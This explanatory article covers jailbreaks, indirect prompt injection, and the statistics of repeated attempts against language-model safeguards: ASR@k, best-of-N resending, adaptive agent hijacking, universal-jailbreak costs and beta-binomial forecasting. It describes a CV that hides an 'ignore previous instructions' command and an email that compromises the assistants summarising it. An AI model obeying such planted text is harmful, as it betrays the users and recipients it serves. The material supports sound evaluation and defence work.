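# Why low per-attempt attack success rates fail against attackers who can retry

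## What an attack success rate measures, and what counts as a retry

Companies train large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI assistants, to refuse some requests, such as those for malware, and to ignore instructions that outsiders plant in the material the models read. This training sometimes fails. To measure how often, researchers attack a model and usually report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks in a given test that achieve the attacker's goal. How well a model with an ASR of 1% is protected depends on how many times an attacker can try, because one success may be all the attacker needs.

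### Two kinds of attack

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the full lyrics of a copyrighted song, and it declines. The user then asks for a scene from a play in which a character sings the whole song, and the chatbot writes out the lyrics. The user is the attacker, and can tell whether the jailbreak worked as soon as they read the answer. The victim is someone outside the conversation. Here it is the songwriter, and in a more serious case it might be people whose computers are infected by malware the model helped write.

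In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by sending email or running code. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides text in a CV instructing the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This can work because the model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Nothing in that mechanism separates the instructions from the material to be scored.

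The candidate is the attacker and never uses the recruiter's system. The recruiter is both the model's user and the victim, which is common according to the taxonomy of AI attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards institute. The recruiter also sees the score, while the candidate learns the outcome days later, by getting an invitation or hearing nothing. An injector therefore often can't see how the model responded, whereas a jailbreaker gets feedback on every attempt within seconds. However, if an injection makes an email assistant forward private messages to the attacker, the attacker knows it worked when the messages arrive, and gets no signal only when it fails.

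### Counting successes

Here, an attempt is one attack submitted to one system, which responds once. The per-attempt rate, p, is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. A tester who allows k attempts at each test case can also report ASR@k, the probability that at least one of them succeeds, averaged over the test cases. Testers of agents often report a similar number, the per-scenario rate, which is the share of test scenarios that attackers broke at least once within the allowed attempts.

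The same set of answers can yield very different attack success rates. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) took 65 requests that OpenAI's GPT-4o had refused, such as requests for ransomware notes and keylogger code, and sent it 25 rewordings of each. (Heverin calls these prompt injections, but they are jailbreak attempts in the sense used here because the user sends them.) GPT-4o refused 95.6% of the rewordings, so the per-attempt success rate was 4.4%, counting partial help as success. But 27.7% of the original requests succeeded in at least one rewording. For GPT-4.1, the two rates were 5.3% and 31.8%. Both models are old and Heverin calls the study exploratory, but it still shows that "about 4%" and "about 28%" can both be honest summaries of one experiment.

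Published ASRs often don't make clear whether they measure success per attempt or per goal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name is misleading because it suggests a fraction of attacks, while most jailbreak papers report the fraction of goals that an attacker reached in any number of tries. They examine a well-known comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and its rival 31%. The higher-scoring method drew 392 answers per request and needed only one of them to pass, while its rival drew a single answer.

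An attack success rate also depends on the judge, the person or program that decides whether each attempt succeeded. For agents, this decision can be fairly mechanical. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), each scenario pairs a legitimate task from the user with a malicious task hidden in the data, and the attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious one. Judging jailbreaks leaves more room for error. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and gave them to three small open models. The success rate was 96.0% according to a judge that only checked for the absence of refusal phrases, but 2.7% according to a model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. The researchers also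 read 50 final answers from one of the target models and found that 31 just translated the request back into English.

Judge errors do the most damage when the true rate is low. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation for a single attempt per request: the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes. Take a true rate of 1% and a judge that catches 90% of real successes and wrongly passes 2% of failures. The measured rate comes out at about 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the recorded "successes" are mistakes. Every further attempt also gives the judge another chance to be wrong, so a rate over many attempts can climb partly on false alarms.

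### Why a second try can turn out differently

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. If the model gives a 98% probability to an opening word that leads into a refusal, 2% of its answers begin some other way, and the model continues from whichever opening was picked. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the random choice favours the most likely tokens. At zero, the software always picks the most likely one.

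Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much refusals vary with sampling settings. He gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed (the number that fixes the sequence of random draws). Depending on the model, the responses to 18% to 28% of the requests changed at least once between refusal, partial answer and compliance. Even at temperature zero, about 5% to 12% changed, which Larsen attributes to rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistent judging. On Llama 3.1 8B, the model he studied most closely, responses to requests for copyrighted text were the least consistent. For 89% of those requests, no single verdict came up in 16 or more of the 20 runs. None of the 15 requests about self-harm varied that much.

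Rewording a request, by contrast, changes the probabilities from which the model draws its answer. Models learn to refuse from examples, and their refusals depend on a request's wording as well as its meaning. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports that swapping a single word in a harmful prompt makes small open models refuse less often, though the effect is modest and the answers become only slightly more harmful. Filters that block known phrasings are also vulnerable to rewording because, as David C observes, there are endless ways to rephrase an attack.

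### Four ways to try again

"The attacker can retry" covers at least four activities, and they have little in common beyond the counting.

An attacker can retry by sending the same text again, which takes no skill because only the random draw changes. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, 100 times each to Llama 2 at an ordinary temperature. The refusal-phrase judge found at least one success for every request, the stricter judge for 50% of them, and an informal reading by hand for about 42%. The 42% is probably the best figure to use, and it is still striking because none of the automatic judges had found a success when each request was sent only once. Chouldechova and colleagues ran a similar test at a very high temperature, with 160 requests from an earlier study, and succeeded on 83% of them within 50 resends. Many of those requests were hardly harmful,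 though (one asked for tips on adult dating apps), so the 83% reflects the method of counting more than the danger.

The attacker can also rephrase the request without using the model's earlier replies to choose the new wording. Heverin's 25 variants were written this way. Best-of-N also works this way, submitting many random variations of one request and keeping the first that succeeds. Because the model's answers depend on wording as well as chance, rephrasing can get answers that resending the same request would almost never produce.

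An attacker can retry by attacking many targets once each. Sending one malicious email to ten thousand addresses gives the attacker ten thousand attempts, even if each recipient's assistant reads the message only once. The risk to any single recipient is still p, but the attacker needs only one attempt to succeed and may not care which. This works only if an attack carries over from one setting to another. CAISI found that attacks its testers developed in a simulated office also succeeded in simulated travel, banking and chat environments.

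Finally, an adaptive attacker uses the outcome of earlier attempts to improve later ones. This means p itself rises as the attack goes on, and a rate measured beforehand may describe only the attacks that existed at the time. In the CAISI tests of an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time. Testers then studied the model on some of the user tasks, wrote new attacks, and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

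*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, notes that near-duplicate repeats, independently sampled variations and adaptive attacks each produce a different curve of success against number of attempts. Published studies also differ in which kinds of retry they test. Some experiments resend or rephrase a prompt without learning from earlier attempts, while contests with human attackers mostly test what attackers can achieve by learning. Measurements on agents may mix several kinds of retry. The results are not interchangeable, so a success rate measured with one kind of retry is poor evidence about another.

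### "99% is a failing grade"

The best-known statement of the danger comes from a talk that Simon Willison, an independent researcher and developer, gave on 2 May 2023 at a webinar for people building applications on language models (Willison, 2023, *Prompt injection explained, with video, slides, and a transcript*). One slide read, "In application security... 99% is a failing grade!" Willison was arguing against a popular proposal to have a second AI inspect the input for attacks, or the output for signs of one. He granted that such a filter might catch 99% of previously unseen attacks, but said that smart and motivated people would keep trying until they found the 1% that got through.

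The argument slightly predates the slogan. Willison (2022) published a first version on 17 September 2022, in a blog post against solving AI security problems with more AI. *Let Technology Solve the Problem* (2022), a commentary from four days later, preserves its wording that a solution that works 99% of the time "is no good". He has repeated the argument since, including in September 2025 against an article in *The Economist* that called for AI engineers to think like Victorian bridge builders, who built in redundancy because they could not trust their iron. He compares the problem to SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers have a complete fix for that attack, and Willison (2025) sees no reason to expect less here. Whether a 99% defence is still worth having is a separate dispute.

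Willison has worded the slogan in two ways that mean different things. In 2023 he spoke of the 1% of attacks that get through, and in 2025 of a 1% chance that an attack gets through. The 2023 wording implies that only particular texts work. Resending one that fails achieves nothing, but an attacker who finds one that works can use it repeatedly on every similar system. The 2025 wording implies that any attempt might work, so an attacker only has to keep trying. The experiments with resending and rewording suggest that real models show some of both.

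Either way, the claim rests on the distinction between accidental failure and deliberate attack, which computer security drew long before language models. Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, contrasted ordinary programming, where things go wrong by accident, with the design of systems that face a hostile opponent. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, called the first Murphy's computer, which has random faults, and the second Satan's computer, where an intelligent adversary tries to make things fail in the worst way at the worst time. In one of Anderson and Needham's cases, a British bank encrypted customers' PINs on their cards but did not tie the PIN to the account number. Accidental damage to a card would hardly ever have given its holder access to a stranger's account. But a criminal with a card encoder discovered that he could write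 someone else's account number onto his own card and withdraw the money with his own PIN, and he taught others to do it.

A 1% fault rate in ordinary use is an average over the inputs that ordinary people send. If an assistant misreads one email in a hundred, the errors fall mostly on unimportant messages, and the user corrects them. The average is of little use when an attacker chooses the inputs, because the attacker can look for cases that fail and return to them. Redundancy likewise protects against random faults, but much less against someone who tests each part for weaknesses.

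If every attempt has the same chance p of success and no attempt affects another, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The actual danger depends on whether those conditions hold and whether the defender can stop the attempts. Attempts may be close to independent when an attacker resends the same text to the same model, but not when a person learns from each refusal. The chance of success also varies by target. In Heverin's data, GPT-4o complied with 16% of the rewordings that asked for ransomware notes and none of those that asked for malware code, so the average describes neither. A company that runs a model can log failed attacks, limit queries and close accounts, if it notices the attacks in time.

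## The arithmetic of independent attempts

A defence holds against k attempts only if all of them fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are also independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't help predict the outcome of another, the probabilities multiply, so all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k.

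If a defence stops 99% of attempts, p is 1%. Ten attempts in a row then all fail about 90% of the time, and a hundred all fail about 37% of the time. An attacker with a hundred attempts therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Nguyen and colleagues do the same calculation for 90 attempts and get about 60%.

Solving the formula for k gives the number of attempts an attacker needs to reach a chosen chance s of success. This number is ln(1 − s) / ln(1 − p), rounded up, where ln is the natural logarithm.

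| Per-attempt rate p | Average attempts to first success | Attempts for a 50% chance | For 90% | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 7 | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 100 | 69 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 693 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 6,932 | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

An attacker whose attempts each succeed with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average. If W is that average, the attacker always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − p it fails and the attacker needs W more on average. So W = 1 + (1 − p)W, which gives W = 1/p. At a 1% success rate the average is 100 attempts, although half of all attackers would succeed within 69, because a minority of very long runs raises the average. Since past failures don't change the odds under these assumptions, an attacker who has already failed 100 times still needs another 100 attempts on average.

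Each tenfold cut in p multiplies the attempts needed for a given chance of success by about ten, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Raising the block rate from 99% to 99.9% is a gain of only 0.9 percentage points, but it multiplies the attempts needed by about as much as raising it from 90% to 99%. The improvement lengthens the attack but doesn't make it impossible, and whether the extra length matters depends on the attacker's query budget. If the attacker has 100 attempts, cutting p from 1% to 0.1% lowers the chance of a breach from 63% to just under 10%. An attacker with 10,000 attempts almost certainly gets through at either rate.

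### What a success costs

If every attempt costs the same, the average cost of a success is the price of one attempt divided by p. At one cent per attempt, a success costs $1 when p is 1% and $10 when p is 0.1%. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on attacks that take several turns of conversation, applies the same formula to test results, dividing the average budget spent on each request by the attack success rate. It scores a defence by dividing this cost by the cost of attacking the same model undefended. A defence that cuts p tenfold without changing the price of an attempt would score 10.

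Attackers who give up after k tries make (1 − (1 − p)^k)/p attempts on average and succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, so they still average 1/p attempts per success, whatever k is. Giving up early therefore reduces their expected spending and their chance of success by the same proportion.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), produced for the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding a jailbreak through repeated attempts. The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques on each of several leading models. They called a combination a "universal" jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Of the 1,000 combinations, 63 qualified against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The estimated cost of finding one was about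 $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini.

Here each attempt is a technique rather than a single message, and checking a technique takes many queries. Timm and colleagues model an attacker who tries each technique on eight requests and runs about a hundred more to confirm it only if at least half succeed. For chemical weapons and Grok 4.5, this attacker spends an estimated $102. One who runs the full check on every technique spends $719, although the same share of techniques work, so cheaper testing lowers the attacker's cost just as a higher p would.

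### One email, a thousand inboxes

An attacker can also spread the k attempts over k different targets. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the example of an attacker who sends an email with hidden instructions to a thousand inboxes, without needing to target anyone in particular. If an AI assistant reads the mail in each inbox and p is 1%, the attacker can expect to compromise 1,000 × 1% = 10 assistants. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that all thousand resist is about 1 in 23,000.

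The risk to a named recipient is still 1% per email. An attacker who wants the finance director's messages gains nothing from the other 999 inboxes and would have to send the director a hundred emails to reach a 63% chance. But if all thousand inboxes belong to one company, and one compromised assistant is enough to expose its files, the exposure is almost certain and the 1% figure badly understates the company's risk.

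The near certainty of at least one compromise depends on the attempts being independent, but the expected total of ten does not. Suppose all the assistants run the same model in the same way, and any given email works on all of them or on none. If 1% of such emails work, the attacker compromises a thousand assistants with probability 1% and none with probability 99%. The average is still ten, but the chance of at least one success drops from almost 100% to 1%. Anthropic's description of an email that "compromises every agent that summarizes it" is close to this all-or-nothing case. The lower chance of success offers little protection, because an attacker could test emails on their own account and send the thousand copies only after finding one that works.

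### The same quantity as a measure of skill

The same probability is used to measure how well a model writes programs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) tested OpenAI's Codex, an early model for writing programs, on 164 programming problems with automatic tests. It reported pass@k, the probability that at least one of k generated programs passes the tests, averaged over the problems. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one program per problem and 70.2% with 100. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) defines pass@k and ASR@k identically, except that pass@k counts solved problems and ASR@k counts successful attacks.

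The quantity is good for the programmer and bad for the defender because, in both cases, the person making the attempts can discard the failures. A programmer who generates a hundred programs needs only one that works, as long as tests reject the broken ones. Similarly, if a model refuses ninety-nine requests and then produces working malware, the earlier refusals have done the defender little good.

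The obvious way to measure pass@k is to generate k programs for each problem and see whether any passes, but the result is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number n, count the c that pass, and work out how often a random choice of k from the n would include at least one of them. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, then C(n − c, k) of those choices contain only failures, and the estimate is

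1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

With n = 200, c = 2 and k = 10, this comes to 1 − (190 × 189)/(200 × 199), or 9.8%.

Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed success rate directly into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a biased estimate. For 2 successes in 200 attempts, or 1%, this shortcut gives 9.6% at k = 10. The bias is small here but grows as k approaches n. If the true p is 1% and a tester makes only 100 attempts, the shortcut's estimates of success within 100 attempts average about 47%, when the right answer is 63%, so the system looks safer than it is. This happens because the formula's curve flattens as p rises. Testers who see no successes report 0%, and the higher estimates from testers who see two or three are not high enough to make up for it.

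Neither method corrects for an inaccurate judge. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of failed attacks as successes, it will report at least one success in 100 attempts 87% of the time, even if every attack fails.

The idea of scaling up the number of attempts, as developers scale up the size of a model, comes from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024). When models were given up to 10,000 attempts at mathematics and programming problems, the share of problems solved at least once kept rising. On a set of real software bugs, an open model solved 15.9% with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. With five attempts per bug, the open model also solved more bugs than GPT-4o did with one, at less than a third of the cost. Attackers can likewise make many crude attempts instead of a few polished ones.

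The title of "Large Language Monkeys" refers to the theorem that a monkey typing at random for ever will eventually type any given text. Brown and colleagues point out that a model that gives every possible text some probability above zero would solve every problem with unlimited attempts. By the same reasoning, it would also produce every harmful answer, so defences have to be compared by how many attempts it takes to break them, not by whether they can eventually fail.

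Brown and colleagues also found that extra attempts help little unless someone can recognise the successful one, which matters to attackers. On one set of mathematics problems, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the share with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when the researchers used standard automatic methods to pick out an answer, the share they got right rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% at best. An attacker who wants song lyrics, or who is waiting for stolen emails to arrive, can easily tell when an attempt has worked. But one who wants a chemical procedure and lacks the training to check it may collect a hundred answers without knowing which, if any, is correct.

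### What zero successes prove

When no attack in a test succeeds, c is 0 and the estimator returns zero for every k, even though the true rate may be above zero. Surgeons have the same problem when they report a series of operations without a complication. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended that they use the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on an event's probability at about 3/n after n cases without the event, provided n is above 30.

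The upper bound comes from the same formula. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The bound is the p at which this would happen only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p, p is about 3/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), and solves for n to decide how many patients a trial needs. By this method, a tester who wants to show with 95% confidence that p is below 1% needs 299 attempts without a success. This matches the 299 in the table because both come from solving 0.99^k = 0.05.

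A test in which every attempt fails therefore shows almost nothing about the risk from an attacker who makes as many attempts as the testers did. Suppose testers make 300 attempts and all of them fail. The upper bound on p is 1%, and at that rate an attacker who also makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of getting through. The chance is about the same for any n, as long as the testers and the attacker each make n attempts. To show that an attacker with 100 attempts has at most a 3% chance, testers would need about 10,000 attempts without a success.

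The bound is pessimistic, however, and the true rate may be far lower. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such bounds in later calculations to be conservative can backfire. They prefer to combine the data with other knowledge and carry the whole range of uncertainty forward. Some rates are zero for practical purposes. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, the Pythia models, a family of small, older open models, solved none of the competition programming problems in 10,000 attempts. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% on p for any one of those problems, but it doesn't show whether a model would succeed after a million attempts or never.

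An upper bound on p also gives a lower bound on the attacker's cost. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They conclude with 95% confidence that, if one exists, finding it would cost an attacker at least $14,200. This bound applies to an attacker who uses the same techniques as the researchers, who deliberately left out methods that refine an attack based on the target's responses.

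### The assumptions

The formula holds exactly when every attempt has the same p, the attempts are independent, the attacker learns nothing that would raise p, and nobody stops the attacker before attempt k. Independence requires each attempt to sample the attacker's prompt, the model's answer and the judge's verdict anew, as Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. The order of the attempts then doesn't matter, and an attacker can run a thousand at the same time.

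If attempts are not independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds can be anywhere from p to k × p, capped at 100%. For ten attempts at 1% each, the range is 1% to 10%, so the formula's 9.6% is close to the worst case. For a hundred attempts, the range is 1% to 100%, so the formula's 63% depends heavily on the assumption of independence.

In the Codex results, one program per problem solved 28.8% of the problems, and a hundred per problem solved 70.2%. If p had been the same for every problem, a hundred programs would have solved practically all of them. They didn't because some problems were much harder than others.

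Learning from earlier attempts, by contrast, raises an attacker's chance of success on later ones. *COGNITION* (2025), a study of AI models that solve CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors), applies the formula only to solvers whose chance of success is the same on every attempt. For solvers that remember earlier attempts and are told whether they passed, it measures success directly.

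The attacker can choose k freely only if nobody interferes. If p = 1% and the provider closes the attacker's account after 20 attempts, the attacker has had an 18% chance of success. The larger numbers in the table apply only if the attacker can open another account.

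## When some targets are much harder than others

Suppose a tester sends a large set of harmful requests to three systems, once each, and 1% of the attempts succeed on each system. On a uniform system, every request has a 1% chance of success per attempt. On an all-or-nothing system, one request in a hundred succeeds every time and the rest never do. On a mixed system, the chance of success varies smoothly across requests, with most close to zero and a few far above the average.

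Suppose p in the mixed system follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Two parameters, α and β, set its shape, and its average is α/(α + β). With α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, the average is 1%, but half of the requests have p below about 0.006%, and roughly one in forty has p above 10%.

The table gives ASR@k for each system.

| System | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | k = 10,000 |
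|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: p is 1% for every request | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% | about 100% |
| Mixed: p follows Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 1% | 7.0% | 22% | 37% | 50% |
| All-or-nothing: 1 request in 100 always succeeds | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

These systems all have the same 1% average success rate with one attempt per request, and the uniform and mixed systems barely differ after ten attempts. After a thousand attempts, the average success rate can be anywhere from still 1% to nearly 100%, depending on the system.

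The results diverge because, when requests differ in difficulty, failures are evidence that the attacker has picked a hard one. On the uniform system, an attacker who has failed 100 times still has a 1% chance on the next attempt. On the mixed system, the chance on the next attempt after n failures is α/(α + β + n), so after 100 failures it is 0.1/110, or about 0.09%. On the all-or-nothing system, a single failure means the request will never succeed.

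The rule that a success takes 1/p attempts on average also stops being useful. If an attacker picks a request at random from the mixed system and retries until it succeeds, the expected number of attempts is the average of 1/p over all requests. That average is infinite because a few requests with extremely small p outweigh all the others, even though the attacker has an even chance of succeeding within about 10,000 attempts.

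### The simple formula as an upper limit

The uniform system, where the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k is exact, has the highest figure in every column after the first. Its figures would also be higher than those of any other mixture with the same average, as long as the attacker doesn't learn.

If one request has p = 0 and another has p = 2%, the average is 1%. After 100 attempts at each, the attacker has no chance of having succeeded on the first request and an 87% chance on the second. ASR@100 is therefore about 43%, compared with 63% if both requests had p = 1%. It is lower because the gain from doubling p on one request doesn't make up for the request that never succeeds. Doubling p less than doubles the chance of success within 100 attempts, since many of the extra successes come after the attacker has already succeeded once.

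The general proof uses the chance that all k attempts at a request fail, (1 − p)^k. Its second derivative with respect to p is k(k − 1)(1 − p)^(k−2), which is never negative, so the curve is convex: a straight line between any two points on it never passes below it. It follows that the average of (1 − p)^k over the requests is at least (1 − p̄)^k, where p̄ is the average of p. (Mathematicians know this step as Jensen's inequality.) Subtracting both sides from 1 gives

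ASR@k ≤ 1 − (1 − p̄)^k.

For k above 1, the two sides are equal only if every request has the same p. ASR@k also never drops below p̄, because extra attempts can't undo a success. The all-or-nothing system stays at this lower limit.

The proof assumes that each request keeps its own p and that attempts at the same request are independent. An attacker who learns from earlier attempts, or just avoids repeating them, can beat the limit. If exactly one of 100 wordings works, someone who tries each wording once is certain to succeed, while someone who picks wordings at random, with repeats, has a 63% chance after 100 attempts.

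The limit applies to repeated attempts at one request. Feng and colleagues show that the simple formula is exact when an attacker picks a new request at random each time, because every attempt then succeeds with probability p̄. On the all-or-nothing system, a hundred attempts at one randomly chosen request have a 1% chance of at least one success, while single attempts at a hundred randomly chosen requests have a 63% chance. Differences between targets therefore protect someone whom an attacker has singled out, but they don't help against an attacker who sends one email to each of a thousand inboxes and needs only one of them to work.

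### Why the average follows a power law

On any single request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, since each attempt multiplies it by 1 − p. The average over many requests often behaves differently. In the best-of-N jailbreaking data that Schaeffer and colleagues examined, and in Brown and colleagues' mathematics results, it approximately follows a power law:

−log(ASR@k) ≈ a × k^(−b),

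where a and b are constants for a given model and test. When ASR@k is close to 100%, the left side is almost equal to 1 − ASR@k, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in attempts multiplies this remaining share by the same factor, 10^(−b). On the mixed system the factor is about 0.8, so the remaining share goes from 78% at 100 attempts to 63% at 1,000 and 50% at 10,000. On the uniform system, the remaining share drops from 37% at 100 attempts to 0.004% at 1,000.

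Schaeffer and colleagues investigated how exponential curves could average to a power law. They first checked each of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and found the expected exponential decline on every one. The power law therefore had to come from differences between requests.

After k attempts, most requests with a per-attempt success rate p well above 1/k have succeeded, and most with p well below 1/k have not. Going from 100 to 1,000 attempts mainly adds successes on requests with p between about 1% and 0.1%, and going to 10,000 mainly adds those with p between about 0.1% and 0.01%. How fast the average success rate rises therefore depends on how many requests fall in each range. If that number shrinks slowly enough as p approaches zero, further attempts keep succeeding on new requests, however large k becomes.

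The theorem that Schaeffer and colleagues prove makes this precise. Suppose that, close to zero, the density of p over requests is C × p^(b−1) for some positive constants C and b. Then for large k,

−log(ASR@k) ≈ C × Γ(b) × k^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers. The main step is to replace (1 − p)^k with e^(−kp), which is accurate for small p, and average it over the density. The integral of p^(b−1) × e^(−kp) is Γ(b) × k^(−b). They also prove the converse under mild conditions: a power law with exponent b can only arise if the density has this form near zero.

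The exponent therefore depends only on the left tail of the distribution, the requests with the smallest p. Fixing the requests that are easiest to attack lowers the average success rate, perhaps by a lot, but doesn't change how quickly the hard requests eventually succeed. If b is below 1, the density rises as p approaches zero and the attacker's progress is slow. If b is well above 1, very hard requests are rare and the share that has not yet succeeded shrinks fast.

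In the jailbreaking data, the success rate against one model, Meta's Llama 3 8B, rose faster than a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that all 159 prompts succeeded within the allowed attempts, so no nearly impossible requests slowed the rise in the average.

It is less clear why the other models have a tail of the right shape. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that people who build test sets deliberately vary the difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to results that form neat patterns. If so, the power law comes partly from how test sets are built, and the same model could have a different exponent on a different set of requests.

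*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, including Schaeffer, 2025) criticises the usual way of forecasting from such a curve, which is to fit a straight line to −log(ASR@k) against k on logarithmic scales. The points all come from the same answers, so their errors are related, and some points are much noisier than others. The power law may also appear only at values of k larger than the tester can reach. The paper recommends modelling the distribution of p directly and using most of the test attempts on the hardest requests, because knowing whether an easy request has a p of 25% or 75% barely improves a forecast for large k.

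### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Feng and colleagues' method, SABER, also models the distribution of p, and assumes that p follows a Beta distribution across requests. A tester makes n attempts at each request, counts the successes, and finds the Beta parameters α and β that make those counts most likely. This is called fitting a beta-binomial model, because p comes from a Beta distribution and each count, given p, comes from a binomial one. A method that first computes a success rate for each request treats p as zero when there are no successes, whereas SABER allows p to be small but above zero.

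Under the Beta assumption, the share of requests that have not succeeded after k attempts has an exact formula, [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + k)/Γ(α + β + k)]. For large k the second factor is close to k^(−α), which gives Feng and colleagues' law:

ASR@k ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × k^(−α).

For the mixed system, with α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, the bracket is about 1.25 and 1,000^(−0.1) is about 0.50, so ASR@1000 is about 37%, as in the table.

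The parameter α corresponds to the exponent b. To halve the remaining share of requests, an attacker must multiply the number of attempts by 2^(1/α), which is 2 if α is 1, 4 if α is 0.5, and 1,024 if α is 0.1. A small α therefore makes risk grow slowly under Feng and colleagues' law, although they say at one point that it makes risk grow rapidly.

They tested the method on 159 HarmBench requests, with three attacks, two target models (Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini) and two judges, which makes twelve combinations. For each, they collected 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true curve, then gave SABER only 100 of them and asked for ASR@1000. The version they prefer starts from the measured ASR@100 and uses α only to extrapolate:

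ASR@1000 ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@100) × (100/1,000)^α.

The paper reports an average error of 1.66 percentage points in its abstract but 1.25 in its introduction. The twelve errors in its results table average 1.66, so the abstract is right. The comparison method put each request's observed success rate into the simple formula, which makes a system look safer than it is, and was off by an average of 12.04 points.

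SABER also tends to underestimate the attacker. It predicted too low a success rate in nine of the twelve combinations and too high a rate in two. In the worst case it predicted 82.5% when the true figure was 88.6%.

The same experiments show that which of two attacks works better can depend on the number of attempts. One attack on GPT-4.1 mini used ADV-LLM, a model trained to write text that makes a harmful request more likely to succeed. Another just scrambled letters and capitalisation at random. ADV-LLM did better with one attempt per request, but random scrambling had overtaken it by 15 attempts. With 1,000 attempts, scrambling succeeded on 93% of requests and ADV-LLM on 75%, according to the HarmBench judge.

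The fitted parameters explain why. For ADV-LLM, α is 0.16 and β is 0.44, so the average p is about 27%. A Beta distribution with both parameters below 1 is concentrated near 0 and 1, so many requests succeed almost every time and many almost never do, much as on the all-or-nothing system. For random scrambling, α is 0.37 and β is 2.14. The average p is only about 15%, but fewer requests have a p close to zero, so further attempts keep adding successes. Comparing the attacks at one attempt would therefore rank them in the wrong order for any attacker who can retry many times.

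Models can also switch rank as the number of attempts grows. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent the same harmful requests repeatedly to several open models. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B with up to about 1,000 attempts per request, but to more requests beyond that.

The Beta distribution is a convenient assumption that doesn't always fit. It passed Feng and colleagues' statistical checks in nine of the twelve combinations. The other three tended to have too many requests with success rates near 0% or 100%. A Beta distribution also gives every request some chance of success, which implies that ASR@k approaches 100% as k grows. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a fraction π of requests never succeeds, so ASR@k levels off at 1 − π. A hundred failed attempts at a request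 can't show whether it belongs to that fraction or has a one-in-a-million chance of success per attempt.

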